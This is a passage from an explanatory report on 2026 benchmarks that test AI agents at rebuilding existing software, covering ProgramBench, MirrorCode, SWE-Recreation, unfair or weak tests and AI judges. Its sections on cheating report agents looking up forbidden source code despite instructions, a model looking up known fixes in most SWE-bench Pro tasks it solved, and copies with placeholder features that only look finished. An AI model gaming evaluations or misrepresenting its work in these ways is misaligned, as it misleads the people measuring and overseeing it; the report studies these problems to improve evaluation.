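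In 2026 three research teams published collections of such projects, and their headline results look hard to reconcile. Yang and colleagues reported in May that none of nine models had fully rebuilt any of the 200 programs in ProgramBench. In June the best of those nine, Claude Opus 4.7, came first on MirrorCode with a 56% success rate, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. In November *SWE-Recreation* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reported that the best of five systems fully reproduced 22.9% of the features checked in copies of real websites and phone apps.

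### A sample of projects and a sample of inputs

The number of projects limits what a tester can conclude about agents in general, however many inputs she tries on each one. ProgramBench has 248,853 hidden tests, but its sample size for this purpose is its 200 programs. If those programs were a random sample from a longer list and a model fully rebuilt none of them, the rule of three would put the model's success rate on the whole list below 1.5%.

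None of the three teams picked its projects at random from a list of things people want built. Yang and colleagues took open-source programs from GitHub that run from a command line, where users type a command and usually get text back. Even the least popular has 202 "stars", GitHub's version of a bookmark. MirrorCode's 25 programs include Unix utilities, bioinformatics tools and interpreters for programming languages. Xu and colleagues chose applications in which users create, change and store things. A confidence interval for any of these benchmarks is therefore only a rough guide to results on other projects.

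In all three benchmarks, the agents also copy existing software. They can try any input on the original and see what happens, which they can't do when a customer wants a new program. But a copy in ProgramBench or MirrorCode can fail a test for wording an error message differently, and a customer may not care about that. The scores could therefore overstate or understate how well agents would build the programs customers ordinarily ask for.

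### How ProgramBench's makers prepared 200 programs

Yang and colleagues used an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 for most of the preparation. For each program, the work had four stages:

1. The agent compiled the original from its source code.
2. It explored the program, its source code, its documentation and any existing tests. It ran the program on many inputs and turned what it observed into tests. It also measured which lines of source code had run, and wrote more tests to reach the others.
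3. An automatic checker flagged weak tests, such as those that only looked at whether the program had ended normally, and the agent rewrote them. The researchers then threw out every test that the original did not pass reliably and every test that a useless dummy program could pass.
4. The agent removed the source code. It left the documentation, a copy of the program that the new agents could run but not read, and files that they could hardly make themselves, such as sample images.

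The checker in the third stage cut the average share of tests that a dummy program passed from 18.5% to 3.7%. The researchers then removed the tests that the dummy still passed.

Yang and colleagues measured the generated tests' *line coverage*, the share of source lines that run at least once during testing. It averaged 79.7% on a sample of 100 programs, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own tests. Many of the developers' tests check small pieces of code separately, so the researchers also looked at 12 projects whose developers test the whole program from outside. On those projects, the developers' tests covered slightly more than the generated ones, 66% against 62%. Coverage was much lower on some programs. The generated tests ran only 13% of the lines in Doxygen, which produces documentation from source code, so an agent's copy could pass them all and still lack most of what Doxygen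 does. The tests also don't measure speed, so a copy of SQLite with a two-hour query like the one Harshanu found could pass if no test reached the time limit.

The median program has 8,635 lines of code and 770 tests. The smallest has 212 lines and the largest 2.7 million.

#### Why the agents had no internet access

The source code of every program in ProgramBench is public, so an agent with a web browser could look it up. Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access, told them cheating was forbidden, and had nine AI judges inspect each run. A majority of the judges found cheating on 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 20% for Gemini 3 Flash, but only 1% for the much weaker GPT-5 mini. In most of the runs judged to be cheating, the agent had looked up the source code.

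The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the tasks for the three stronger models, so these percentages are uncertain. The researchers blocked internet access in the main test instead of trying to detect cheating afterwards.

### ProgramBench's first scores

Each of the nine models had one attempt at each program, with a limit of 1,000 steps and six hours. No attempt passed every test. Opus 4.7 passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs, Opus 4.6 on 2.5% and Sonnet 4.6 on 1.6%. The other six models did not reach 95% on any program.

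Despite the score of zero, 207 of the 1,800 attempts passed at least three quarters of the tests. These attempts were spread over 88 programs, so an observer who saw only the best attempt at each program would conclude that agents pass most of the tests on 44% of programs, although only 11.5% of attempts did this well. The models did better on small tools, such as fzf, which searches lists, than on large systems such as the video software FFmpeg. Yang and colleagues warn that the share of tests passed does not reliably measure how much of a program works, since a single failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw.

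In 98.1% of attempts, the agent submitted its program before reaching the limits on time or steps, and usually far too early. GPT-5.4 typically issued 17 commands and wrote nearly all its code in one go. In about 40% of its attempts, it never changed a file after creating it. Its attempts cost $0.33 on average, compared with $3.81 for Opus 4.7.

#### An agent that forgot what it had read

A later study, *SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026), shows how an agent can finish early and leave out whole features. The study followed GPT-5.5 as it rebuilt gomplate, a program that fills in text templates and has a large library of functions, arranged in groups for tasks such as mathematics or handling network addresses. The agent read the full list of groups on its fourth turn but never mentioned six of them again over its remaining 25 turns. It stopped there, although it could have taken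 hundreds more turns, and its finished program lacked all six groups, which caused 126 tests to fail.

Chen and colleagues then split the job between two agents. The first only investigated the original program and wrote down what it did, including its error messages and the effects of combining options. The second wrote the new program using those notes. Across four models and all 200 programs, this raised the share of tests passed by between 6.9% and 21.3%. Some of the gain may come from the extra work of a second agent rather than from the order of the steps. Either way, ProgramBench's first scores partly reflect its very simple harness, which Yang and colleagues chose to make differences between models stand out.

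#### What the agents' code looked like

Among the attempts that passed at least three quarters of the tests, the agents' programs had a median of 1,173 lines in three files. The originals had 3,068 lines in 15 files. Missing features explain some of the difference, but the agents also tended to put everything in one place and write fewer, longer functions. Users wouldn't notice, but programmers maintaining the code might. In Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks John Yang ProgramBench*, Yang says that a model which scored 80% with single-file Python programs would have achieved something meaningful, but that "we can ask more out of the models".

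#### After the first week

*ProgramBench original results* (2026), a copy of the official tables from 10 May, still ranks Opus 4.7 first, with no program fully rebuilt. Two days later Lieret (2026), one of ProgramBench's makers, announced that GPT-5.5 had become the first model to solve a task. It did so at two settings for how long it reasons, writing the program in C at one and in Python at the other. He added that GPT-5.5 at its highest setting was significantly better than Opus 4.7 on every measure. The statement that no model can fully rebuild any of the programs was out of date within a week of the paper, although GPT-5.5 had solved only one of the 200 programs, or 0.5%.

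Several generations of models have come out since then, so these scores are a poor guide to what agents can do in December. To interpret newer scores, readers need to know which model and which set of tasks produced them. Claude Fable 5, released in June, has safeguards that hand some requests to a weaker model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* gives a fallback rate of 100% for ProgramBench, so a ProgramBench score under the name Fable 5 would at least partly measure the weaker model. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* has a similar name to ProgramBench but is a separate set of 50 tasks, with added checks on whether the tests are fair.

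### MirrorCode: fewer programs and far more money

Epoch AI developed MirrorCode with METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do on their own. They published preliminary results in April as "Evidence AI can already do some weeks-long coding tasks". Epoch AI announced the full version on 26 June in *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

As in ProgramBench, agents get a program's documentation and a copy that they can run but not read, and they have no internet access. The program they write must reproduce the original's text output exactly, including error messages. The tests come from three sources: the original program's own tests, real-world data, and inputs written with the help of a language model. Epoch AI keeps an average of 34% of the tests hidden, and agents can run their program against the rest whenever they like. A task counts as solved only if the program passes every test,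 visible and hidden.

Agents could try to cheat by handing in a program that secretly calls the original. To prevent this, Epoch AI copies the agent's code to a separate computer environment without the original and scores it there. The team also told an agent to get a high score by cheating, and it failed with the current set-up. This is reassuring, but a stronger model might think of methods that this agent didn't.

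#### Rebuilding gotree

The best-known result is a copy of gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary family trees. The original has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI reports that Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, and estimates that a programmer without AI would need two to 17 weeks. That range is wide because it is a judgement, as nobody has timed a programmer on the task.

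The best copies of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. The one failure involved an unusual case in a rarely needed command that changes dates in a tree. Under the benchmark's rule the task remains unsolved, but Epoch AI treats the copies as nearly perfect, which is reasonable because few gotree users would ever run into the fault.

#### The June results

Opus 4.7 solved 56% of tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32%, The Decoder reports. Every model reliably rebuilt small programs such as uuid, which generates identification codes, but no model solved any of the large ones. Failed copies usually still passed at least 90% of the tests. One of the harder programs is Pkl, Apple's language for configuring software, which has 61,000 lines of code according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 466*.

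The overall rates depend heavily on how many easy programs are included. Ten of MirrorCode's 25 programs are in the Small group. If every program counted equally, a model that rebuilt only those ten would score 40%. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, and says they were limited to simpler programs such as a calendar. Much of the progress from 30% to 56% therefore probably came from medium-sized programs.

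Epoch AI's public leaderboard omits the Small group. For each of the other 15 programs, a model writes one version in a common language, usually Go, and one in Ada, which far fewer programmers use. It has three attempts at each version, so a score summarises 90 attempts. Because six attempts share each program, the score is much less certain than one based on 90 independent attempts. Agents may now use up to ten billion tokens and seven days per attempt. The original study had no time limit and capped tokens at one billion for all but the large programs. One attempt at a large program ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. Scores on the leaderboard can't be compared directly with those in the original study.

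#### Did the models remember the programs?

MirrorCode's programs are open source, so the models have probably seen their code during training. A model that could reproduce gotree from memory would pass the tests without showing that it can design a program. Epoch AI therefore screened the programs for signs of memorisation. It reports that agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild some that did. The team concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results but may have contributed to them.

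The successes on programs without signs of memorisation are more useful evidence than the failures. The most famous programs also tend to be large, so a model may remember more of one than of a small program and still fail to rebuild it. A screen for memorisation can also miss less exact knowledge. An agent that has read gotree's code may be unable to repeat any of it, yet still know which data structures work well for the job.

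If agents have to write the copy in a different language from the original, reciting the original code won't help them, but they can still use that looser knowledge. When Yang and colleagues required this on ProgramBench, the scores of both Opus models fell noticeably, while those of the three GPT models unexpectedly rose by 4.2%. A fall could mean that a model had relied on memorised code, or that the new language suited the program less well. The cleanest check would be to have agents rebuild programs whose source code has never been public.

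### SWE-Recreation: copying an application by using it

Command-line programs suit automatic testing because their output is mostly text, but most people use software with buttons and menus. The 54 applications in SWE-Recreation include the websites of Reddit, Notion and Google Maps, and Android apps such as the video player VLC. An agent sees only the screen and can only click, tap, scroll and type. It gets no documentation and no access to the application's code. It can explore the application for any length of time before building its own version.

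#### The checklists

Xu and colleagues grade the copies against 1,446 hidden requirements, each a complete multi-step task, such as filtering a list, editing an entry and confirming that the change appears elsewhere. About one in five also requires the change to persist after reloading the page or restarting the app. To write the requirements, a person used the application and took 20 to 40 screenshots, GPT-6 Astra drafted a checklist from them, and a second person checked it against the real application. The researchers left out anything that one computer can't reproduce properly, such as payments or work shared between several users.

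GPT-6 Astra also grades the copies, by operating each one on screen. It gives full credit for a requirement that works, half for one that partly works, a quarter for a placeholder that looks like the feature but doesn't do its job, and nothing for one that is broken. Four experts reviewed 20 samples of its grading and agreed with more than 95%. With so few samples, even if they were random and the experts agreed with every one, by the rule of three the error rate could still be as high as about 15%.

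#### Results

The published results cover 16 websites and all 26 Android apps, which is 42 of the 54 applications. Each of five systems (a model and its harness) attempted each application once.

| Model | Full | Partial | Placeholder | Broken | Average credit | Actions while exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.9% | 52.2% | 15.9% | 9.0% | 0.530 | 134 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 18.9% | 45.9% | 21.3% | 13.9% | 0.472 | 168 |
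| GLM-5.3-Flash | 13.5% | 39.4% | 11.7% | 35.3% | 0.362 | 103 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 13.4% | 30.7% | 25.8% | 30.2% | 0.352 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.2% | 34.3% | 21.1% | 39.3% | 0.277 | 59 |

About one in six of the features checked in Kimi K3's copies, and one in four in GPT-6 Sol's, were placeholders that would have looked finished in a screenshot. A tester has to click a button, and sometimes reload the page, to find out that nothing happened.

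The two leading systems explored the most before building. Opus 4.8 took 59 actions on average, spent 25 minutes and made about one round of corrections for every six applications, though it could have continued much longer. Xu and colleagues warn that they haven't shown more exploration causes better copies. The ranking may also reflect the harnesses as much as the models, and it leaves out GPT-6 Astra, which was the judge.

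The researchers tried to separate features that an agent never found from features that it found but could not build. A second AI judge looked through screenshots of each exploration for evidence that the agent had reached each feature. For Kimi K3, it found such evidence for 38% of the requirements, which is probably too low because the judge saw only some of the screenshots. Kimi K3's copies earned an average credit of 0.60 on those requirements. Agents therefore appear both to miss features and to have trouble building the ones they find. They also earned credit for features that they had apparently never seen, perhaps because some are easy to guess, such as deleting a note in a note-taking app.

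An application's score also depends on which features its checklist emphasises. On the websites, features for browsing and navigation averaged 0.49 credit, while those for automating repeated tasks averaged 0.06. Of the 36 requirements for the planning tool Trello, 26 concern automation, so a copy that handles everyday lists and cards quite well could still score badly.

### Why the headlines differ

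Opus 4.7 fully rebuilt 56% of MirrorCode's programs but none of ProgramBench's. The model was the same and both benchmarks require a perfect score on every test, so the gap must come from the programs, the tests and the conditions under which the agents worked.

| | ProgramBench | MirrorCode | SWE-Recreation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 200 command-line programs | 25 command-line programs | 54 websites and Android apps |
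| What agents can consult | Documentation, running original | Documentation, running original, visible tests | Running original, on screen only |
| Share of tests hidden | All | About a third | All |
| Limit per attempt | 6 hours, 1,000 steps | 1 billion tokens, more for large programs | Too generous to matter |
| What the headline counts | Programs that pass every test | Programs that pass every test | Requirements that work fully |

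Size explains at most a small part of this. ProgramBench includes very large programs such as FFmpeg, but half of its programs have fewer than 8,700 lines, and gotree has 16,000. In the first results, no model fully rebuilt even the smallest programs.

Spending differs much more. Opus 4.7 used $251 on gotree, about 66 times its average for a ProgramBench program. Raising ProgramBench's limits alone would not have changed much. Opus 4.6 ran out of time on 29 of the 200 programs, but nearly all the other agents stopped on their own with time to spare.

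The visible tests are a more likely cause. An agent working on MirrorCode can run hundreds of tests, and if 40 still fail, it can tell that the program is unfinished and which failures to fix. An agent working on ProgramBench has to write its own tests, and if it has missed six groups of functions, it won't test them. Fitting the program to the visible tests can't by itself explain MirrorCode's higher scores, because a solution must also pass the hidden tests. Researchers could measure how much visible tests help by giving agents two thirds of ProgramBench's tests, or by withholding MirrorCode's visible tests.

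The tests also differ in the behaviour they cover. ProgramBench's test-writing agent could read the source code and targeted lines that had not yet run, many of which handle rare options and errors. MirrorCode's tests come partly from real-world data, which mostly exercises common uses. ProgramBench's sampling of inputs is therefore closer to directed testing, and MirrorCode's is closer to operational testing. The same faulty copy of a program could easily fail ProgramBench's tests but pass MirrorCode's.

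SWE-Recreation's 22.9% isn't directly comparable with either figure because it is the share of requirements that worked, so an app can contribute to it even with most of its features missing. Xu and colleagues would have reported a far lower figure if they had counted only applications in which every requirement worked, and Yang and colleagues' figure would have been far higher as an average share of tests passed.

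Customers can judge an agent's chances by the benchmark whose conditions are closest to their own. The company with the PDF viewer has an established viewer to imitate, 1,000 tests that the agents can run and money for a week's work, so MirrorCode is the better guide for it. The match is imperfect, because a viewer displays pictures and MirrorCode's programs produce text. Someone who gives an agent a program to imitate, supplies no tests and accepts the first version it submits should expect results closer to those on ProgramBench.

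## When the check itself is wrong

ProgramBench and MirrorCode count a program as rebuilt only if it passes every test, so a single unfair test can make a perfect copy fail. A weak test lets through a copy that doesn't work. Testers tend to hear about unfair tests first, because people have a reason to complain when their program fails and rarely complain when it passes too easily.

### Two commands missing from the manual

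In an online discussion of ProgramBench, a critic called the benchmark impossible. The agents that rebuild a program can only read its documentation and run it, but the agent that wrote the tests could also read the source code, so it could test behaviour that nobody would find from outside. The critic's extreme example was a program with a back door that opens only when somebody types a secret phrase. A copy without the back door would fail any test that used the phrase, however thoroughly its builder had explored the original.

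The critic also gave a real case from seqtk, one of the 200 programs, which processes files of genetic sequences. Its tests use two commands, `hrun` and `kfreq`, that the critic could not find in the documentation the agents received. `hrun` finds stretches where one letter repeats, and `kfreq` counts short patterns. According to the critic, the test-writing agent knew that both were undocumented.

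Yang and colleagues anticipated this kind of complaint. They report auditing all 200 tasks and finding no test that used an option or command missing from the program's documentation. They also argue that an agent can discover anything a test checks by running the same command on the original program. That is a good answer to complaints about unusual inputs to a known command, but it doesn't help an agent that has never encountered `kfreq`.

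The audit and the critic can't both be right about seqtk unless they used different versions of the tests or different definitions of documentation. Anyone with a copy of the task could check which is right in minutes by listing the tests that use the two commands and searching the supplied files and help text for the commands' names. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published the answer.

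Two commands in one program can't explain why the first nine models fully rebuilt none of the 200 programs. At worst, they make seqtk unsolvable, which lowers the highest possible score from 100% to 99.5%. GPT-5.5 solved a task within a week of the paper and newer models have solved more, so the claim that the whole benchmark is impossible is wrong. Still, if the critic is right about seqtk, the audit missed a fault that other tasks could share.

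The discussion also covered 79 tests in one program's test suite, about 10% of the total, that were marked as having failed on the original program. These tests don't count towards the score. Yang and colleagues discard any test that the original doesn't pass reliably, so the marks mostly show that this filter worked.

A program can pass a test on one computer and fail it on another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Fable 5.1 reports that when the company ran ProgramBench, the original program passed less than 90% of its own hidden tests on 34 of the 200 tasks. Anthropic took this as a sign of unreliable tests and left those tasks out. A tester who kept such tests would mark faithful copies as failures. The *System Card* doesn't say whether Anthropic's count included tests that Yang and colleagues had already discarded.

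### Copying a program bug for bug

Even a well-documented program can be very hard to copy exactly. One programmer who tried MirrorCode tasks by hand, to see how a person would do, doesn't recall ever passing every test. A tool that automatically generated odd inputs helped a lot. But some of the original programs had bugs, which an exact copy must reproduce. The programmer had to work out what the original's author had intended and what had gone wrong, then spoil a clean design to copy the mistake. Differences between computers, such as in how they handle fractional numbers, caused more mismatches.

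The MirrorCode team spent much of its time removing programs that seemed unfair. Yang and colleagues instead treat everything the original program does consistently as part of the specification, because they found that people can't agree on which details matter. The eighth decimal place of a result is irrelevant in most software, but it could be important in a program that calculates a satellite's path. They identified five tasks where such details might decide a test, including a calculator, a plotting tool and a simulator of molecules, but found no tests in those five that depended on them.

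Nobody appears to have measured how people do on ProgramBench. Yang and colleagues estimate that an average program could take a person or a team days, weeks or months to recreate. Some readers objected that a score of zero means little if people would also score zero. Others replied that benchmark makers can't wait months for a person to finish each task, and suggested letting people use AI to show that the tasks are possible. This is a good objection to citing the zero as proof that agents are worse than programmers, but the agents' copies still differed from the originals.

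### Tests that accept only one solution

Tests can also be unfair when they require details of the code that users never see. OpenAI gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports that it no longer uses. A user of pylint, a tool for checking Python code, had asked for its output to show the type of each value, as in `a : String`. The hidden test began by loading a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the request. An agent that solved the problem with a function of any other name failed before the test checked its output.

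OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but now estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken too. Some tests require things the instructions leave out, while others check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. ProgramBench and MirrorCode avoid the problem with function names because their tests only run the finished program from the outside.

Anthropic describes similar flaws in other benchmarks. In BenchCAD, models write code that draws industrial parts, and the grader used to reject a correct shape if the code delivered it in a slightly different form. The instructions also mixed up all four camera views. In a set of 71 physics problems, experts had to correct the wording of 31.

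The corrections look justified, and the BenchCAD project has adopted those two in its official version. But a company that tests its own models has more reason to look for mistakes that lower their scores than for ones that raise them. If it corrects only the first kind, every correction raises the scores.

### One set of results, several pass marks

When every test is fair, somebody still has to decide how many of them a program must pass. Yang and colleagues report three measures for the same attempts:

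| Model | Programs that passed every test | Programs that passed at least 95% of tests | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 3.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 2.5% | 52.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.6% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 38.3% |

One could truthfully report that Opus 4.7 rebuilt nothing or that it passed half of the tests. Which model comes out ahead also depends on the measure. Opus 4.7 leads at the 95% mark, with six programs to Opus 4.6's five, while Opus 4.6 has the higher average, but neither lead is large enough to mean much.

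For Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, the figures in circulation are 7%, 55.5% and 87.6%:

- **7%** is the share of the 200 programs that passed every test, or 14 programs. It comes from Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a page by a company that tests models independently. Vals AI ran the model at its highest effort setting and ranks it third of 66.
- **55.5%** is the share that passed at least 95% of their tests, according to websites that collect benchmark scores. It equals 111 of 200 programs, so it could come from the same run as the 7%. However, it appears neither on Vals AI's page about the model nor in Anthropic's account of its ProgramBench tests.
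- **87.6%** is Anthropic's own figure for the average share of hidden tests passed. It covers the 166 programs that remained after the company dropped the other 34, and counts only tests that the original passes. Anthropic used the same simple harness as Yang and colleagues but removed the six-hour limit.

These definitions are easily left out. AnotherWrapper's *ProgramBench*, a ranking for people choosing a model to buy, puts Fable 5.1 first of the two models it scores, at 87.6%, but doesn't explain what the percentage counts. Over four months, the best score rose from 0% to at least 7% by one standard and from 52% to about 88% by another. Someone who compared May's 0% with the 87.6% would be mixing the two standards, and might conclude that agents had gone from rebuilding nothing to rebuilding nearly everything.

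Even those comparisons are rough. Fable 5.1's average over all 200 programs could be from 73% to 90%, depending on how it would have done on the 34 missing ones. The 7% may be slightly too low if Vals AI's tests included some that the original fails. If all 34 programs were impossible to pass, the model would have solved 14 of 166, or 8.4%, instead of 14 of 200.

Fable 5.1, like Fable 5, hands some requests to an older Claude model, which did a little of the work. In Anthropic's comparison of single agents with teams of agents on ProgramBench, Fable 5.1 handed off at least one request in 72% of attempts, but this affected under 1% of the steps. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives a 100% fallback rate for Fable 5, which may likewise overstate how much work was handed off. The help matters more on other benchmarks. When Vals AI counted every assisted task on SRE Bench as a failure, Fable 5.1's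 score fell from 22.9% to 10.7%. Vals AI gives no such figure for ProgramBench.

#### Passing 770 tests out of 770

Passing every test gets harder as the number of tests grows. The median program in ProgramBench has 770 tests. If a copy has a 99.9% chance of passing each one, and the results are independent, its chance of passing them all is 0.999^770, or about 46%. The table repeats the calculation for the programs with the fewest and the most tests.

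| Chance of passing each test | All of 224 tests | All of 770 tests | All of 14,645 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 11% | 0.04% | practically zero |
| 99.9% | 80% | 46% | 0.00004% |
| 99.99% | 98% | 93% | 23% |

If a model's chance of passing each test rose from 99% to 99.9%, its average score would hardly change, but its chance of passing all 770 tests for a program would go from almost zero to nearly 50%. Two equally good copies can also get different verdicts just because one program has more tests.

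Real failures are not independent, so the table can't predict an actual score. One fault usually breaks several tests. For example, GPT-5.5's copy of gomplate lacked six groups of functions and failed 126 tests. If every faulty copy failed exactly 77 of its 770 tests, an average pass rate of 99.9% would mean that 99% of copies were perfect, compared with 46% if failures were independent.

The strict rule makes sense for a program that must replace another without anyone noticing. For most other purposes, the distribution of scores is more useful. Yang and colleagues' benchmark has public scores for each task, so a reader who finds 95% too lenient and 100% too strict can recount at 99%. The critic of ProgramBench suggested weighting the tests, with perhaps 100 points for an essential feature and one for a rarely used option. That would keep `kfreq` from counting as much as a central command,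 but someone would have to choose the weights, and people could argue about those too.

### Tests that almost any program passes

Weak tests are harder to notice because the software passes them. Yang and colleagues show several that their automatic checker caught. One required little more than an asterisk somewhere in the output. An especially bad one ignored any error that occurred while it was examining the output, so nonsense would have passed.

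The researchers also measured how much weak tests can inflate a score. On the same tasks, four leading models scored 20 to 30 percentage points lower with the stricter tests than with the earlier ones. The order of the models stayed the same, so the weak tests would have misled people about how good agents are much more than about which model is best.

An agent can also pass a sound test in a way the tester didn't intend. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest setting, looked up the known fix in 63% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks it solved instead of working it out. The repaired software may have been good, but the score was weak evidence of how the model would handle a bug that nobody had fixed yet.

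### AI judges

Many kinds of work have no single correct output that a program could check, so testers increasingly ask a language model to judge the result. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows how badly this can fail. The Center and Scale Labs maintain the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as designing a ring or animating an advertisement. People compare each result with what a paid professional delivered. An agent's score is the share of projects where they judge its work to be at least as good.

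Because human judging is expensive, the Center built an AI judge, an agent that opens both pieces of work in the proper applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers adjusted its strictness on the work of four older AI systems until it accepted about 3% of projects overall, close to the 3.3% that people had accepted. They then tried it on two newer models.

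| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older systems, used to adjust the judge | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of nearly three and Opus 4.8 by a factor of more than two. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so the Center considers it useful for tracking relative progress. But it is not very good at measuring how far apart they are. People accepted a third more of Opus 4.8's projects than of GPT-5.5's, while the judge accepted only 5% more.

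The adjustment matched only the overall acceptance rate. A judge can accept 3% of projects, just as people do, and still accept the wrong ones. When nearly all the work is poor, this mistake is hard to notice.

One project shows what a judge can miss. The client supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted, among other things, realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it had used an image generator, and its actual 3D model of the room was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file and look at the room from several sides to discover this. The Center thinks its judge fails because current agents are weak at operating the software needed to do so, which is also one reason the agents' own projects fall short.

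The way the newer models worked may also have contributed. The Center now pairs each agent with a second AI agent that criticises the work, and the first agent keeps revising it until the critic accepts it or the money runs out. This improves the results, but it also means that the AI judge often receives work that a similar reviewer has already accepted, much as a program built against visible tests has already passed them. The Center doesn't report whether the judge is more accurate on work done without a critic.

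Language models used as judges also tend to favour their own output, which is a reason to be wary when the same model builds and grades a program.

Replacing one judge with another can change a score more than most improvements between models do. On DRACO, a benchmark of research reports, the choice of judge shifts scores by 10 to 25 points, though again it doesn't change the order of the systems. DRACO's original judge, Gemini 3 Pro, is no longer available, so Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 and warns that the resulting scores aren't directly comparable with the published ones.

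Judges sometimes disagree because the rule they are applying is unclear. Nine AI judges checked ProgramBench attempts for cheating. In one task, an agent had read the source code of other people's libraries stored on its computer. Five judges called this cheating, and four thought it was fine because the agent had not read the code of the program it was copying. In another task, an agent looked up the public documentation of the program's own code package. Four judges called this cheating and five did not, so the attempt counted as honest. In both cases, a clearer rule would have helped more than a tenth judge.

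### How to check a check

A tester should run the trusted program on every test, on the same computer as the new program. If the trusted program fails a test, she should drop that test for every program and report how many she dropped. She should also run a program that does nothing useful, and drop or rewrite the tests it passes. Both runs take little effort, and they catch unreliable tests and very weak ones.

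Running the tests on the original program doesn't catch tests of undocumented behaviour, because the original passes those. To find them, the tester can pick 50 tests at random and give them to someone who has only the materials the agents had. For each test, this person looks for a line of documentation or help text that would lead a builder to the behaviour. If there is no such line, the test is unfair, or at least belongs in a separate score.

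She should then closely review a random sample of both passes and failures. Suppose the PDF viewer passed on 70 of 100 files. If her check is wrong about one result in ten, 7 of the passes are really failures and 3 of the 30 failures are really passes. Reviewing only the failures would raise the score to 73, while reviewing everything would lower it to 66. In practice she can review perhaps 30 passes and 30 failures and estimate the rest. If all 30 passes hold up, up to about 10% of all the passes could still be wrong, by the rule of three. A small review can therefore expose a bad check but can't prove that a check is very good. It also helps if the reviewer doesn't know which program or model produced each result.

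A pass rate counts all failures equally, so the report should also state how serious each failure is and what it takes to repair. Because a folder was missing from a list, Claude's C compiler could build almost nothing on some new versions of Linux, but the failure was obvious and the repair was tiny. The 11 faults that Codex repaired in the same compiler were harder to notice and more dangerous, because they made programs print wrong answers without any warning. A tester can judge severity by running other software that depends on the new program and seeing what stops working, as the critic of ProgramBench also suggested. To measure how much a repair takes, the tester can give the failure to an agent, record the time and money it needs, and rerun all the earlier tests in case the repair broke something else.

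Finally, the verdict should include a date and the exact versions of the program, the tests, the model and any AI judge. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, for example, rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in under eight months. AI judges also go out of date, so anyone who relies on one has to keep paying people to grade a sample of each new model's work, and adjust the judge when its grades differ from theirs.
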